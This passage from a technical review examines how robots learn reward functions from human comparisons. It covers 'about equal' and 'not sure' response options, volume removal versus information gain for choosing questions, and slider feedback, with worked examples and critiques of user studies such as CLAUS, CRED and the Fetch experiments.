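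*STAIR* therefore favours pairs from the same stage, which it identifies by how quickly the robot gets from the situation in one clip to that in the other. In a second experiment, labellers judged whether the two clips in a pair came from the same stage, with 50 judgements per task. This time the researchers shuffled the questions so that labellers did not know which method had selected each pair. The labellers judged more of *STAIR*'s pairs than PEBBLE's to be from the same stage. One PEBBLE pair compared a window that was already closed with an arm still closing it, while a *STAIR* pair showed two ways of closing the window.

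Luan and colleagues did not test whether people answer same-stage questions more accurately, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Two clips from the same stage are likely to have closer returns than two from different stages, and the experiments in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* found more errors when returns were close. The main tests of *STAIR* could not have detected such errors because they used a scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher return, however small the gap.

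## Forced choice against "about equal" and "not sure": tests with people

The posture study offered a "can't decide" answer, but it differed from *S-EPOA* in too many other ways to show what that option changes. Showing that requires asking people the same kind of question with and without the option. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in robotics, described in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*. They tested CLAUS (Comparison Learning Algorithm for Uncertain Situations), a program that accepts "about equal" as an answer and learns from it. They reasoned that forcing an undecided person to choose produces noise, whereas the indecision is useful because it suggests that the two options have similar costs. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the best trajectory has the lowest cost.

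### Judging lines instead of robots

CLAUS is meant for learning preferences about robot behaviour, but the participants judged which of two lines was longer. Because the length of a line can be measured directly, unlike a user's preferences about a robot's motion, the researchers could tell which answers were wrong and whether CLAUS had learned correctly.

A poster by Holladay and colleagues lists three hypotheses: the wording of the middle answer would affect how well people performed, accounting for uncertainty would reduce the number of questions, and doing so would be as accurate as forcing an answer. To test the first, they tried two labels, "I am not sure" and "About equal". Slides from a talk they gave show "About equal" in the main comparison with forced choice.

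CLAUS needed fewer questions than the forced-choice methods and was nearly as accurate. *Active Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Sharkov, Ahmad and Jeewajee, summarises the paper similarly, with slightly lower accuracy for CLAUS, and adds that people enjoyed using it more. The abstract, poster and talk don't give the number of participants, error rates or results for the two labels. The loss of accuracy could therefore be one percentage point or several, and it is unclear whether the wording of the labels mattered.

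Fewer questions also don't necessarily mean less noise. An answer with three options carries up to 1.58 bits of information, compared with one bit for a forced choice. Even if the person never makes a mistake, picking out one of 81 equally likely cost functions takes at least seven forced choices but could take only four three-option answers. Some of the reduction in questions may have come from this extra information per answer.

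### How "about equal" becomes evidence

CLAUS gives each possible answer a weight, based on the costs c(A) and c(B) that a candidate cost function assigns to the options:

- choosing A: exp(γ(c(B) − c(A)))
- choosing B: exp(γ(c(A) − c(B)))
- "about equal": exp(−(c(A) − c(B))² / ε²)

The probability of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The coefficient γ plays the same role as β, and ε is the person's tolerance. The weight of the middle answer shrinks with the square of the cost difference, more slowly when ε is larger.

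The plate-reaching robot shows what the program gains. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to ideal speeds of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second, and asks the person to compare speeds of 4 and 6. The cost is the distance from the ideal speed, and γ is 1. The forced-choice column uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

| Ideal speed | Before the question | After a forced choice of 6 | After "about equal", ε = 1 | After "about equal", ε = 2 |
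|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 33% | 8% | 1% | 11% |
| 5 m/s | 33% | 33% | 99% | 78% |
| 8 m/s | 33% | 59% | 1% | 11% |

A forced choice leaves the probability of 5 exactly where it was, whichever speed the person picks. "About equal" makes 5 the clear favourite.

The strength of the evidence depends on ε, which is unknown. CLAUS therefore treats every pairing of a cost function with a tolerance as a separate hypothesis. It groups the hypotheses that share a cost function and picks questions that help to separate the groups, rather than questions that only help to find ε. If tolerances of 1 and 2 are equally likely in the example, an answer of "about equal" raises the probability of 5 to 87%.

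At an exact tie, the model gives all three answers a weight of 1, so the chance of "about equal" is one third whatever the person's ε. Participants in the posture study were undecided about 60% of the time at the smallest gaps, which no value of ε can reproduce. The later threshold model, which Bıyık and colleagues use, can fit such people because a larger δ raises the share of "about equal" answers at a tie.

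### A larger test with dots

Research on image quality provides much better data on the response format. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) asked 254 crowdworkers which of two images contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. The researchers used dots rather than compressed photographs because light compression can make a photograph look better than the original, so the right answer would be uncertain.

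Every participant answered 40 such questions with a "not sure" option and 40 without, in random order. The images stayed on screen for five seconds, and participants had three more seconds to respond. Ten very easy questions in each format, with about 450 dots against 300, checked whether people were paying attention. The researchers excluded 19 participants who got three or more of these wrong or left five or more questions unanswered. The table groups the remaining 235 participants' answers by the difference in the number of dots.

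| Extra dots | Forced choice: right | With the option: "not sure" | With the option: right, when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 59% | 13% | 59% |
| 12–20 | 67% | 12% | 69% |
| 22–30 | 78% | 9% | 78% |
| 32–40 | 82% | 7% | 84% |

People chose "not sure" surprisingly rarely. When the images differed by only two dots, they still picked one 400 times out of 464 and were right 210 of those times, barely better than chance. In the posture study, by contrast, people were often undecided but highly accurate when they did choose. The crowdworkers in the dot study may have been less cautious, or may have worried that "not sure" would look like poor work, since only people with a high approval rate on earlier jobs could take part.

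The option also did little to reduce errors in the answers people gave. Across all the differences, their choices were right 72.5% of the time when they had the option and 71.7% when they had to choose.

People who said "not sure" probably knew more than they thought. Without that option, the same participants gave 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones in place of their 931 "not sure" answers. If the option changed nothing else, about 65% of the guesses it replaced were right, with a margin of roughly 13 points if the answers are independent. Forced guesses can therefore contain a weak but real signal, which a program loses if it discards every "not sure" answer.

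### Mental load, fit and agreement with the truth

Jenadeleh and colleagues concluded in favour of the "not sure" option, but the benefits they measured were modest. After each format, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire with six scales, each from 0 to 100. Only mental demand showed a statistically significant difference, with a median of 77.5 under forced choice and 75 with the option. With six scales tested, one result at that level of significance could easily be chance. The median overall workload was 57.5 in both formats.

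To compare the quality of the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the share of right answers at each difference in dots:

P(right) = ½ + ½Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here x is the number of extra dots, Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, σ sets how gradually the curve rises, and μ is the difference at which people are right 75% of the time. The researchers counted each "not sure" as half right and half wrong, as the psychologist Gustav Fechner did more than 150 years ago.

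| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit of the curve (deviance; lower is better) | 37.0 | 23.3 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and extra dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Threshold μ, in extra dots | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| Width of the 95% interval for μ | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Under forced choice, the curve fitted badly enough to be rejected (p = 0.008), but it fitted acceptably when people had the option (p = 0.27). A correct curve would give a deviance of about 18, give or take 6, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. Accuracy also rose somewhat more steadily with the number of extra dots when people had the option, although the uncertainty ranges of the two correlations overlap. The threshold estimate was slightly less precise.

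The threshold also shifted by almost two dots. Jenadeleh and colleagues leave open which value is closer to the truth, but the scoring convention probably explains the shift. Counting "not sure" as half right gives people a score of 50% on questions where they would have guessed correctly about 65% of the time. This lowers their measured accuracy and raises the threshold. A robotics study that split its "not sure" answers evenly could underestimate its users' accuracy in the same way.

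### How far dots and lines resemble robot preferences

Counting dots and judging lines are purely perceptual tasks, in which everyone agrees on what "more" means and nobody has to weigh speed against safety. None of the dot pairs was an exact tie, so a participant who said "not sure" had failed to see which image had more dots. The results therefore apply best to robot trajectories that look alike, and provide little evidence about someone who can see both trajectories clearly and likes them equally.

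Image-quality researchers pool many people's answers to estimate one curve, while a robot usually has to learn what one person wants from a few dozen answers. A small improvement in a curve fitted to over 9,000 answers per format may not be noticeable in a few dozen. However, a study of actual preferences gives some support for a "not sure" option. Jenadeleh and colleagues cite research from 2001 in which people comparing hearing aids answered more consistently on retesting when they had that option.

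### What the two labels mean

"About equal" means that the person judges the options to be equally good, while "not sure" means that they don't know which they prefer. Someone whose ideal speed is 5 metres per second can be quite certain that 4 and 6 are equally good, so "about equal" would be accurate. Someone else may watch one car overtake quickly and another wait behind a lorry, and have no idea which they would rather ride in. "About equal" would be misleading here, because they might turn out to have a strong preference after a few real journeys.

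The distinction matters because CLAUS treats the middle answer as evidence that the costs are close. In the plate example, "about equal" is 137 times as likely at a tie as at a gap of 2 when ε is 1, and seven times as likely when ε is 2. The dot experiment suggests that "not sure" can be much weaker evidence. Participants gave that answer only about twice as often with 2–10 extra dots as with 32–40. A program that treated "not sure" as a near-certain tie would often have been wrong.

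That ratio comes from pooled answers. A few people who say "not sure" at every level of difficulty could make the pooled answers vary less with difficulty, even if everyone else said it only for close pairs. A program can allow for this by learning how each person expresses uncertainty. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (2025) adds a calibration step for each user, so that the same stated level of uncertainty means roughly the same thing from different people. In its experiments and user studies, the method predicted more accurately and received better user ratings than earlier methods.

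People may also ignore the exact wording and use any middle button to mean "I'd rather not choose". The first CLAUS hypothesis was about whether the wording matters, so it is unfortunate that the result is missing.

### "I don't know" in a driving study

The comparisons in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) offered only two answers, A or B, although Bıyık and colleagues list the paper among the studies that added an "About Equal" option. The study offered "I don't know" on a second question, which asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. The seven features included the car's speed, its distance from other cars and its position in the lane.

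A person can know which trajectory they prefer without knowing why, so answering "I don't know" to the feature question doesn't show whether the trajectories are equally good. When someone gave this answer, the program ignored the feature question but still learned from the comparison.

Basu and colleagues modelled "I don't know" as the answer people give when all the features seem to contribute about equally to the difference. With seven features, a person picking at random has about a 14% chance of choosing each one. The simulated person said "I don't know" when every feature's probability of being chosen was within 6.6 percentage points of that. They estimated this margin from a pilot study.

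In simulations with one true reward function, this option raised the probability that the program assigned to the true reward after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the program also tried to predict "I don't know" answers and choose its questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.003, about as low as when it never asked about features. Basu and colleagues suspected that the model of the user interacted badly with volume removal, their method of choosing questions. This doesn't contradict the CLAUS result, because CLAUS updates its estimate of the cost function when someone answers "about equal", whereas this program used its predictions only to select questions.

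Ten students then answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with the extra feature question in a user study. They could skip questions if they were unsure, but Basu and colleagues don't report how often they did. In a final test, participants chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. The two cars were trained with different kinds of questions, so we can't tell from this result how much the freedom to skip contributed.

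The pilot study suggests that asking people to name a feature as the reason for their choice can also reduce noise. Among a few real users, the average rationality coefficient for comparisons was 1.6 when they only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named a feature. At a reward gap of 0.5, those values correspond to 69% and 94% correct answers. Naming a reason may have made people think more carefully. But the program also chose different pairs for the two formats. The pairs shown with a feature question differed in only a few features, which probably made them easier to compare.

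## Near-identical questions in the Driver, Tosser and Fetch studies

Basu and colleagues chose their questions by volume removal, which gives a pair of identical trajectories the highest possible score. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with their proposed replacement, information gain. They tested both methods on a simulated car (Driver), a simulated throwing robot (Tosser) and a real Fetch robot arm, first with simulated users and then with real people. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) is a longer journal version that reports the same experiments, corrects some of the theory and adds another user study.

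### Why identical trajectories score so well

A program that uses volume removal gives each plausible reward function a weight. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a person with that reward function would have given that answer. The weights now add up to less than before, and the loss is the volume removed. The program asks the question with the largest expected loss, which for two options is

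expected loss = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is its average prediction that the person will pick the first option. The loss is greatest, at one half, when p is 50%.

Suppose the plate-reaching robot gives equal weight to ideal speeds of 2 and 8 metres per second, and β is 1. If it shows the same 5 metres per second twice, either answer has a 50% chance whatever the person's ideal, so any answer halves both weights. The total falls by half, which is the largest loss possible, but the weights stay equal, so the robot has learned nothing. If it instead shows 4 and 6 and the person picks 6, the weight of 8 shrinks to 88% of its old value and the weight of 2 shrinks to 12%. The total again falls by half, but now 8 is far more likely than 2. Volume removal can't distinguish these cases because it measures the loss before the program rescales the weights to add up to one.

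Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for any number of options K, no question can score above 1 − 1/K, and that showing one trajectory K times reaches this limit. They call this repeated question "the" best solution in their 2019 theorem and "a" best solution in the journal version. The journal wording is more accurate because the useful question about 4 and 6 scores just as well.

Sampling error can favour near-identical pairs, especially at the start. Before the first answer, the program treats every direction of the reward weights as equally likely. Every reward function that favours A has an opposite that favours B, so p is exactly 50% for every possible pair. But the program estimates p from 100 sampled reward functions, so its estimates are slightly off. They are closest to 50% when the two trajectories are nearly the same, because then every sampled function predicts about 50%.

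In the main experiments, the researchers generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and had the program score them all. Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's earlier success to searches that got stuck on a useful question before finding a trivial one. That can't happen when the program scores every pair, so the method may have done worse in these experiments than it would in ordinary use. However, information gain also did better than volume removal in simulations that searched freely for new trajectories.

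### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Information gain, the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's, is also the amount by which the program expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. As a formula, it is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

where H is entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits, when one answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely.

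The table applies both methods to the plate example, with ideals of 2 and 8 equally likely and β = 1:

| Speeds shown (m/s) | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.527 bits | 0.473 bits |
| 2 and 8 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.025 bits | 0.975 bits |

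All four questions get the same score under volume removal. One answer about 4 and 6 gives more information than 60 answers about 4.9 and 5.1, and the identical pair has the lowest information gain of any question the robot could ask. The two measures take about the same amount of computation.

The second term comes from the Boltzmann formula, so it depends only on the assumed β and the reward gap, not on what a person can see in a video. If β were 5, the question about 4.9 and 5.1 would be worth 0.16 bits, 22 times as much, although the two speeds would look just as similar. If the assumed β overstates people's reliability, the program will therefore still choose hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their approach.

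Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The researchers assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops once no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. This spares people many increasingly uninformative questions at the end of a session. The 2019 paper claimed that picking the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık and colleagues drop that guarantee in the journal version because it requires a stronger mathematical property than information gain has when each question depends on earlier answers.

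### What participants reported

The researchers recruited 15 people for Driver and Tosser and 12 for the Fetch arm. In Driver, a car shares a road with another vehicle, and the features are the car's lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other vehicle. Tosser throws a capsule-shaped object towards baskets. Its features are how far and how high the object flies, how often it flips, and how close it lands to a basket. The Fetch arm reaches for a goal while avoiding an obstacle. For the human study, the researchers removed speed from the arm's features and had the arm move directly to its final position.

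Participants first ranked the features by importance. They then made 30 forced choices, 15 on pairs chosen by volume removal and 15 on pairs chosen by information gain, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each pair. After each choice they rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They also answered yes or no to "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?"

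At the end of the Driver and Tosser sessions, participants saw two more trajectories, each optimised for the reward function that one of the methods had learned. They rated how strongly they agreed that the information gain trajectory fitted their preferences better. The researchers left the Fetch out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

| Result in favour of information gain | Driver | Tosser | Fetch |
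|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing was easier | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer pairs that people couldn't tell apart | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | no significant difference |
| The final trajectory fitted better | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | not tested |

The papers show the averages as bars without printed values, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size.

Asking about both ease and visible difference was useful because it can separate two kinds of near tie. Someone who can't tell two trajectories apart should answer "no" to the second question, while someone who sees the difference but likes both equally should answer "yes" and give a low rating for ease. The Fetch results suggest that the second kind occurred there, because volume removal's questions were harder even though people didn't report significantly more indistinguishable pairs. But with only 12 participants, the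 study could have missed a real difference in the number of indistinguishable pairs. The papers don't report how many pairs people found distinguishable but hard, which would have settled this.

The tests on the ease ratings may make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers used a two-sample t-test, which treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. If they entered every rating separately, 15 participants would supply 225 ratings per method, and ratings from one person are not independent. The test on indistinguishable pairs is sounder here because it compares each participant's two counts. The wording of the final question may also have biased answers towards information gain, since the statement always favoured that method and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires.

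None of these measures is an error rate, because participants answered according to their own tastes and the researchers had no correct answers to check against. They also don't report repeating any questions to test consistency. Participants who saw no difference still had to choose, and the program treated their guess as a preference. If the features of the two trajectories are also nearly equal, a wrong guess has little effect on what the program learns. In the plate example, a wrong answer about 4.9 and 5.1 lowers the probability of the true ideal only from 50% to 45%. The main problem is that a question is wasted, which matters when there are only 15. The better final trajectories may therefore be due more to useful questions than to the absence of misleading answers.

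In the journal version's additional study, 15 people trained a real Fetch arm in two ways: with five demonstrations, and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They preferred the robot trained with comparisons but did not find that system significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. One found it "tricky" to work out what the comparisons were about and wanted to be told, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better. Bıyık and colleagues take this comment as a sign that volume removal can produce extremely difficult questions. It could also mean that the participant had trouble seeing a relevant feature, which can happen under any method of choosing questions.

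*APReL* (2021), a later software library for this kind of learning, still offers volume removal alongside information gain and other criteria, but notes that volume removal often presents very similar trajectories. One of the other criteria, regret, suits cases where the aim is to find the best behaviour rather than the whole reward function. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which the easier questions chosen by information gain could mislead people into thinking that the robot had not understood what it had in fact learned.

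### A threshold for "about equal"

Better questions are one way to deal with near ties, and an "about equal" answer is another. The threshold model that Bıyık and colleagues use for this answer builds on one published in 1977. If the reward gap R(A) − R(B) is g, the probabilities are

- choosing A: P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))
- choosing B: P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))
- "about equal": (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

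The three probabilities add up to one. When δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula reduces to the ordinary forced-choice model. With a larger δ, an option needs a bigger lead to be picked as often. When A leads by exactly δ, people choose it half of the time.

At an exact tie, the chance of "about equal" simplifies to (exp(δ) − 1) / (exp(δ) + 1). With δ = 1, the value in most of the simulations, this is 46%. The following table contains calculations from the formula, not measurements of people:

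| Reward gap | Forced choice: wrong | δ = 1: "about equal" | δ = 1: wrong | δ = 1.39: "about equal" | δ = 1.39: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 46% | – | 60% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 22% | 5% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 0.7% | 6% | 0.5% |

The second value of δ is ln 4, or about 1.39, at which the model predicts 60% indecision for an exact tie. People were undecided at roughly that rate on the pairs with the smallest gaps in the posture study, but not all of those pairs were exact ties. The model predicts less indecision when there is a gap, so a δ fitted to those answers would probably be higher. For example, if people are undecided on a pair 60% of the time, right 32% and wrong 8%, the model matches those rates with a δ of about 1.6 and a reward gap of about 0.84 in the model's units.

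"About equal" is fairly weak evidence of a tie under the threshold model. In the example used for CLAUS, with possible ideal speeds of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second, calling 4 and 6 about equal raised the probability that the ideal speed was 5 to between 78% and 99%. The threshold model with δ = 1 raises it only to 51%, because it still gives "about equal" a 22% probability at a gap of 2. This smaller update is safer if people often use the middle answer for pairs that aren't close.

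### What the extra answer did for simulated users

All the participants in the Driver, Tosser and Fetch studies had to pick a trajectory and could not answer "about equal". These papers' evidence that this option reduces wrong answers and speeds up learning therefore comes entirely from simulated users.

The simulations covered the three robots and an abstract system with six variables, called LDS. For each task, the researchers drew 100 random reward functions and generated answers from the choice model, with δ = 1 when "about equal" was available. Bıyık, in his 2022 thesis, also states the rationality coefficient, β = 1. Bıyık and colleagues counted the average number of wrong and "about equal" answers per simulated user:

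| | Information gain, forced choice: wrong | Information gain, with option: wrong / "about equal" | Volume removal, forced choice: wrong | Volume removal, with option: wrong / "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 2.8 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 6.0 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

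The "about equal" option cut wrong answers by between a half and two thirds. Choosing questions by information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than choosing them by volume removal, particularly early on. But simulated users gave between three and five "about equal" answers for every wrong answer avoided, which suggests that many of them replaced correct choices. The model predicts that about 61% of "about equal" answers do so at a gap of 1.

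The program also learned faster with the option under both methods. The researchers measured learning by alignment, the average cosine between the true reward weights and the program's plausible estimates of them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Information gain produced higher alignment than volume removal with or without the option.

Volume removal benefited partly because the option stops an identical pair from being its best question. With three possible answers, a question scores highest when all three are equally likely. At δ = 1, the probabilities for an identical pair are 46%, 27% and 27%, which are not quite equal. But this benefit depends on δ. At δ = ln 2 (about 0.69), each answer has a probability of exactly one third, so an identical pair is again a best possible question.

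The simulated users were also rather indecisive. The researchers scaled each feature to a variance of 1 across random trajectories and the vector of reward weights to a length of 1. If the features are uncorrelated and roughly normally distributed, a user with δ = 1 would call about 35% of random pairs "about equal". The crowdworkers who counted dots said "not sure" on about 10% of questions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but someone who rarely uses the middle answer would gain less from having it.

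Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations in two versions to find out how much of the improvement came from the "about equal" answers themselves. In one, the program learned from these answers as usual. In the other, it discarded them and removed each question that had received one from the list so it would not be repeated. With both ways of choosing questions, the program learned better when it used the answers in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, but using them made very little difference in LDS.

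The result matters for studies that let people skip questions, since a skip discards the same information. The test compared only the two versions with the "about equal" option, so it doesn't show that skipping is worse than a forced choice. The result also depends on people saying "about equal" for the reason assumed in the model. If some people say it when they weren't paying attention, discarding those answers could be better.

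A new user's δ is unknown, so a further simulation had the program estimate it together with the reward weights. Each of 100 simulated users had a δ drawn at random between 0 and 2, which meant that a user would answer "about equal" between 0% and 76% of the time when two trajectories were exactly tied. The program was initially given only the constraint that δ couldn't be negative. It learned more slowly than a program given each user's δ, but faster than one limited to forced choices.

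This makes the option more practical, and the range is wide enough to include the 60% from the posture study. But every simulated user followed the threshold formula exactly and kept the same δ throughout. A real person might say "about equal" more often when tired, or more often for one feature than another. The simulations don't show how much of the advantage would remain if users varied in these ways.

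### What a 2026 study measured in people

Newer studies of question selection still rely on forced choices and ratings of ease. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people aged 20 to 39 rate the same statement about ease that Bıyık and colleagues had used, but after each method instead of after each question. Participants also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

*CRED* also chooses questions by information gain, but its program generates the candidate trajectories by sampling plausible reward functions, keeping a varied subset and computing the best trajectory for each. Each candidate is therefore what some plausible user would want, so pairs are more likely to differ clearly. The program also searches through imagined environments, for instance by moving objects on a table or changing a road's surface, until it finds one in which the pair is especially informative.

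Tung and colleagues compared this with two other methods. RR-DR applies information gain to random trajectories in random environments, so it is close to the 2019 method. MBP takes trajectories from a robot that follows the program's current best estimate of the reward, with some random exploration. For each task, participants made six forced choices between trajectories drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads, and participants learned that grass might use more energy.

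| Median result | *CRED* | RR-DR | MBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the imposed reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the imposed reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of *CRED*'s advantages were statistically significant except its lead over RR-DR in reward accuracy on the table task. RR-DR also used information gain but received the lowest median ease rating, so information gain does not guarantee easy questions. Participants disagreed widely about RR-DR, with the middle half of their ratings spanning 3.75 points on the seven-point scale. Its random trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, which may have made them confusing to judge. RR-DR had been competitive with *CRED* in simulations of the delivery task, but the simulated users had no difficulty interpreting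 odd routes.

The correlation in the table compares the learned reward with the imposed one over a grid of feature values. It shows whether the method worked overall, but a low value could mean that the participant made mistakes, that six correct answers were not informative enough, or that the participant's judgement reasonably differed from the imposed reward. That reward penalised each point on the arm's path over electronics twice as heavily as a unit of path length. The task instructions, as the paper describes them, were only to avoid electronics, with no guidance on how long a detour was worth taking.

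Tung and colleagues do not report how often individual choices contradicted the imposed reward, how many pairs people couldn't tell apart, any results from repeated questions, or a fitted β. Counting the contradictions would need no new experiment, since the imposed reward determines the gap in reward between the two trajectories in every pair. If participants answered six questions per task with each method, the study contains 900 choices that could show how errors change with this gap. These choices would also help to explain the outliers on the table task. Tung and colleagues suggest that the outliers may come from participants who didn't follow the instructions, but with so few answers per person, one or two honest mistakes might have had the same effect.

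## A slider instead of a choice

A forced choice shows which trajectory a person prefers, but not how strongly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people mark the strength of their preference on a slider, where the middle means no preference and either end means a strong one. If people can use the slider reliably, near ties need no special treatment, because the person can leave it near the middle.

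### From reward gap to slider position

The model numbers the positions from −1 (strongly prefer B) to 1 (strongly prefer A). A person who makes no errors puts the slider at

position = (R(A) − R(B)) / (α × G), cut off at −1 and 1

G is the largest reward gap between any two available trajectories, and α is a personal saturation level between 0 and 1. Someone with an α of 0.5 pushes the slider all the way once the reward gap between the two trajectories being compared reaches half of G. The program estimates α for each person together with the reward weights.

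The model then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the nearest position on the slider. The user studies used steps of 0.1, which gives 21 positions. With a step of 1, only −1, 0 and 1 remain, so the slider becomes a question with three answers, the middle one neutral.

Take the plate-reaching robot and a person whose ideal speed is 8 metres per second. The largest possible gap is 8, between speeds of 8 and 0. If α is 0.5, the slider reaches its end at a gap of 4. A comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 has a gap of 0.2, so the error-free position is 0.2/4 = 0.05, almost in the middle. The table adds noise with a σ of 0.35, the value used in the user studies:

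| Reward gap | Position without noise | Slider: wrong side / middle / right side | Three answers: wrong / "about equal" / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 39% / 11% / 50% | 6% / 84% / 10% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% / 9% / 72% | 2% / 75% / 24% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6% / 4% / 90% | 0.2% / 50% / 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1% / 0.2% / 99.7% | 0% / 8% / 92% |

At the smallest gap, noise puts the slider on the wrong side 39% of the time. Many of those marks are harmless, since −0.1 still indicates that the two speeds are close. But about one mark in five would land at −0.3 or beyond, which looks like a mild preference for the worse option.

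The three-answer columns are less believable. They come from rounding everything between −0.5 and 0.5 to "about equal". At an exact tie, the model predicts that answer 85% of the time whatever the person's α, but people in the posture and dot studies were undecided less often than that, even on the closest pairs. This matters because Wilde and colleagues used the rounded version as their baseline.

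### Why the proof needs a noiseless user

Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions, a slider never leaves a larger worst-case error than a forced choice. After someone chooses A, every reward function that scores A at least as high as B is still possible. If they instead mark the slider partway towards A, the only reward functions still possible are those that score A higher by exactly the marked amount. If they mark A's end, A must score higher by at least α × G. In both cases the remaining reward functions are a subset of those the choice would have left, so the worst of them can't be worse than the worst after a choice.

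The argument assumes that the true reward function is always in the smaller set, but one careless mark can remove it. Suppose a person's ideal speed is 8, and they use a slider to compare speeds of 4 and 6. The slider saturates at a gap of 4, and the program has this value, so the correct mark is 0.5 towards 6. If the person stops at 0.3, a program that assumes no noise calculates a gap of 1.2, which fits only an ideal of 5.6, and permanently rules out 8. A forced choice would have kept every ideal above 5, including 8, because the person would still have chosen 6.

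A program that allows for more noise is safer. If it assumes σ is 0.35, someone whose ideal is 8 is about 85% as likely to give a mark of 0.3 as someone whose ideal is 5.6, so the program learns little from that mark. If it assumes σ is 0.1, the figure is 14%, and the same mark badly misleads it.

Even with noisy answers, a slider gives at least as much information on average as a choice among three answers, provided the program has the right noise model and the three-way answer is a rounded version of the same noisy impression. In that case, the program can work out the rounded answer from the slider position. Either condition may fail with people. Someone may compare the options more carefully when asked only to pick the better one than when also deciding how far to move a slider. The noise model also keeps α fixed, so it is wrong if a person marks a moderate preference at 0.3 early in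 the session and at 0.7 later.

The simulations were designed to meet both conditions. On a driving task with ten features and a σ of 0.1, when the program chose questions by information gain, alignment after 20 questions was 0.90 with the slider and 0.79 with choices. (The paper's text gives 0.86 and 0.77.) When σ was 0.3, the slider still produced higher alignment, but its lead in predicting held-out answers nearly disappeared.

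### Two studies with the Fetch robot

The user studies compared the slider with the three-answer version, which Bıyık calls "weak pairwise comparisons" in his thesis, and had no forced-choice condition. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites the slider paper as showing that graded comparisons beat "strict binary preferences", but the slider paper tested forced choice only in simulations, where it did slightly worse than the three-answer version.

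Eighteen people took part in the first study and 14 in the second. They all participated remotely, watching videos of a Fetch arm bringing a customer a drink. The researchers prepared 120 trajectories, which differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the path, the orientation of a pan, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. Participants first passed a short quiz on the interface and wrote down their preference on each factor, to encourage consistent answers.

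In the first study, everyone answered ten random questions with three possible answers, ten random questions with the slider, and ten slider questions chosen by information gain. In the second, everyone answered ten questions in each format, all chosen by information gain. Participants in both studies also answered ten random slider questions that the program did not learn from. The order of the sets was random.

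Wilde and colleagues set σ from a pilot with three men, who each answered 20 slider questions and ten three-answer questions. They tried values from 0.05 to 1 and kept 0.35, which best predicted ten held-out slider answers. That is three and a half times the noise in the main simulations. It includes imprecise placement of the slider and everything else the model fails to explain, such as a missing feature or uneven use of the scale. They accept that such a high value suggests the model may be inaccurate.

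The main measure was the log-likelihood of the ten held-out answers, the logarithm of the probability that the program had assigned to them. Values closer to zero are better. After each set, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well the best trajectory under the learned reward fitted their preferences. The ranges are standard errors.

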